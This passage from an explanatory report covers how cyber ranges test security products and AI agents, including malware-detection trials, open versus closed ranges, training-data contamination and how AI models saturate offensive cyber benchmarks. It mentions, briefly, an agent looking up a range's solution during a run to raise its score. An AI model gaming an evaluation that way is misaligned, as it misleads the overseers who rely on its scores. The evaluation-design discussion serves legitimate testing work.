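2. delivered one file and waited about 90 seconds,
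3. opened or ran the file and waited again, and
4. saved the results and shut the machine down.

The trials took about 15 hours per product with some 2,000 machines running at once, and would have taken about four and a half years if run one after another.

The team copied all the machines for a product from one template and stopped the products from updating themselves or contacting the Internet. Before each full test, they tried about 1,500 representative files to catch faulty settings. If a trial failed for technical reasons, the software retried the failed step, then restarted the whole trial up to three times before discarding it.

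The machines' clocks were still sometimes wrong, so Nichols and colleagues had to correct some timestamps when they scored the results. The Windows machines tried to get the time from the Internet, which they could not reach, and normally didn't correct their clocks during the first minute after starting. Heavy load on the servers also made the machines' clocks run slow.

The six products designed to run on users' computers detected between 45% and 65% of the malicious files. With 50,000 such files, chance alone would change each figure by less than half a percentage point. Programs that stayed inactive during the test may have caused a larger error. Many malicious programs do this in an environment that doesn't suit them, and Bridges and colleagues made little effort to check that each one ran as intended. A program that stayed inactive once would probably do so every time, so repeating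 the test would not remove this error.

For the intrusion-detection challenge, Nichols and colleagues tested about a dozen products at the same time. A device copied the network traffic and sent an identical stream to each product. The background traffic averaged 1.25 gigabits per second, and some tests used four times as much. About 400 machines imitated ordinary users and responded to attacks. Measurements travelled over separate network cards so the products could not learn to recognise the experiment from the measurement traffic.

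This comparison is unusually fair, but it works only for passive monitoring products. Testers can start two AI agents from the same snapshot, but the runs diverge as soon as the agents choose different commands.

The original team can repeat these results more easily than another team can reproduce them. Bridges and colleagues at Oak Ridge published the core of their software, but the rules of the challenge forbid them to name the products, so another team can't test the same ones. They also ran the malware challenge on trial licences for the virtualisation software because they needed the systems for fewer than 60 days, but anyone who keeps such a range running has to pay for licences.

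### Open and closed ranges

Anyone can download the code and data for AgentCyberRange, the Fudan test suite, so other teams can check the scoring for mistakes, rebuild the networks and test new models on them. Liu and colleagues argue that without open ranges, few people can run realistic tests, which makes it hard to notice new risks early.

An open range can end up in a model's training data, or an agent can look up the solution during a run. Either raises the score without any improvement in the agent's skill. A closed range avoids this for longer, but outsiders can't check whether the network was as hard as the tester says, or whether a fault gave the agent an advantage. For example, AISI itself disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, and a reader without access to the range could hardly have found it.

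A company can also withdraw a closed platform. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention Battlegrounds, a service on which an earlier study had pitted AI attackers against AI defenders. Its owner, Hack The Box, discontinued it, so nobody can repeat that study.

Nyberg and colleagues released the evaluation data from their incident-response study and the simulator in which they trained the defenders. The data include the alerts and the logs of what the simulated staff and the attacker, Lore, did. The team can't share Lore or the range, so other researchers can check the analysis and train new defenders, but they can't test those defenders against Lore.

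Testers could also publish a generator but keep the ranges it produces secret, or publish a range that looks different but works the same way as the secret one. If a model scores much higher on the published version, it has probably memorised details. The best time to publish a whole range is after testers have retired it. Outsiders can then check the old results, and little harm is done if the range enters training data. Testers should first make sure that the next range doesn't reuse the retired one's design.

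### How ranges age

A range can't be used to compare models once they all solve it. AISI built Zero Energy after a model had solved *The Last Ones*, and expected the new range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

Models with the same perfect score can differ in reliability. A model with a true success rate of 97% has a 69% chance of completing all twelve runs, so twelve successes can't distinguish it from a model that almost never fails. Time and cost can still show differences after scores reach 100%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took just over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's.

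AISI's shorter tasks have reached the same limit. Even with the restricted token budget, Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time. The longest would take a human expert about 12 hours, so AISI can't tell at what length the model would begin to fail. Irregular's test of complete attacks, CyScenarioBench, has not reached this limit. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%.

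The software in a range also ages. A range frozen in 2026 may still give repeatable scores in 2028, when many companies no longer use that software. Age may also explain part of the gap noze reported between GPT-6 Astra's scores on the old and rebuilt versions of ExploitBench, because the model may have seen the old vulnerabilities in training. Another possible explanation is that the new vulnerabilities are harder.

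Updating the range makes it relevant again, but new scores can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. Testers can partly fix this by running the same models on both versions. If three models each score about 20 points lower on the new version, testers can more easily compare a later model's score with the earlier results. This requires the old models to remain available, which favours open-weight ones. But in AISI's tests those models lagged furthest behind on the ranges, and a model that scores zero on both versions doesn't show how they differ in difficulty.
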